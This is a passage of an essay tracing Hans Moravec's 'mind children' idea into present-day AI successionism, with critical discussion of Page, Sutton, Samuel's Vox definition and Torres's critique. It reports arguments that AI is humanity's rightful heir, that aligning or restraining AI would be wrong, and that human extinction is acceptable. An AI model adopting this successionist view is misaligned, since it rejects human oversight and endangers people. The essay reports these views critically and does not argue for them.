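Moravec's ideas now have a larger following than they did when he was promoting them. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) traces a dream of escaping the body from Moravec and Kurzweil to their "more contemporary emissaries". *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026), a *Guardian* article, opens at a dinner party in Silicon Valley, where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that it was amazing to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said they were lucky to have been born when they could upload their minds instead.

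Moravec wanted there to be mind children, and he expected them to differ from their parents and eventually leave them behind. The host, by contrast, wants to do without children because he expects to continue existing himself. Given his own view of uploading, Moravec would also have had to warn the guests that they were gaining time rather than immortality.

Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* reports two views closer to Moravec's conclusion. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

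Sutton's first phrase also appears, word for word, in Moravec's synopsis of *Robot*, and in his second Sutton asks for much the same thing as bowing out. Page's argument is different. To call someone speciesist is to accuse her of unfairly favouring her own kind, whereas Moravec asked people to welcome the machines because they are our own kind, our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". The two arguments don't combine well, because if it is wrong to prefer humans for being ours, it is equally wrong to prefer machines for that reason. In any case, a person can object to being killed without thinking that her species is better than any other.

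The recent name for this family of views is AI successionism. In *Vox*, the journalist Sigal Samuel defined successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution. They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it would be wrong to suppress them or even to align them with human values. For the same reason, they would hand over the world to AIs even if that meant our extinction. The statistician Olle Häggström has also written about successionism on Substack.

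Moravec agrees with Samuel's successionists that machines will be humanity's heirs, and he is prepared to accept human extinction. But in the 1990s he wanted human law in every robot company, no votes for robots, and superintelligences tame enough to look after us. The successionists would presumably count all of this as suppressing the machines. He also didn't base his case on machines being morally better than people. Even in 2026, he only doubts that anyone can restrain the machines, whereas a successionist thinks restraint would be wrong even if it worked.

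In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, published on 6 October 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that the term draws attention to people who want to build entirely new beings to replace us, and away from a larger group who want to become the replacement. This larger group hopes for an AI that will let them merge with machines or upload their minds, so that posthuman versions of themselves take over from the biological species. Torres regards both groups as pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue in public about which kind of extinction is better.

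Torres has a point about the name, because someone who worries only about robots as heirs could easily overlook a plan in which the heirs are transformed billionaires. The examples are less convincing as evidence of what particular people want. Torres cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has said that we need to merge with machines to survive. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits and that they carry risks. In these remarks, neither man recommends getting rid of everyone who stays biological, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never recommend that in public.

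Moravec fits into both of Torres's groups. He expected some of our successors to be robots and others to be former humans, and he thought the difference between them would fade. If he was right, the two groups disagree about how the succession starts, and their disagreement may matter little to how it ends. It hardly matters for people who stay biological, since neither kind of successor would need them.

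Some people want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans. Torres thinks this "coexistence view" is totally implausible, because humans would be useless to the posthumans while using up resources the posthumans wanted. Moravec's retirement plan is a version of the coexistence view, with taxes, votes and police clauses, and he expected it to last only "for a while". He and Torres therefore largely agree about what would happen to biological humans once something more capable was in charge, but Torres thinks this is a reason not to create it.
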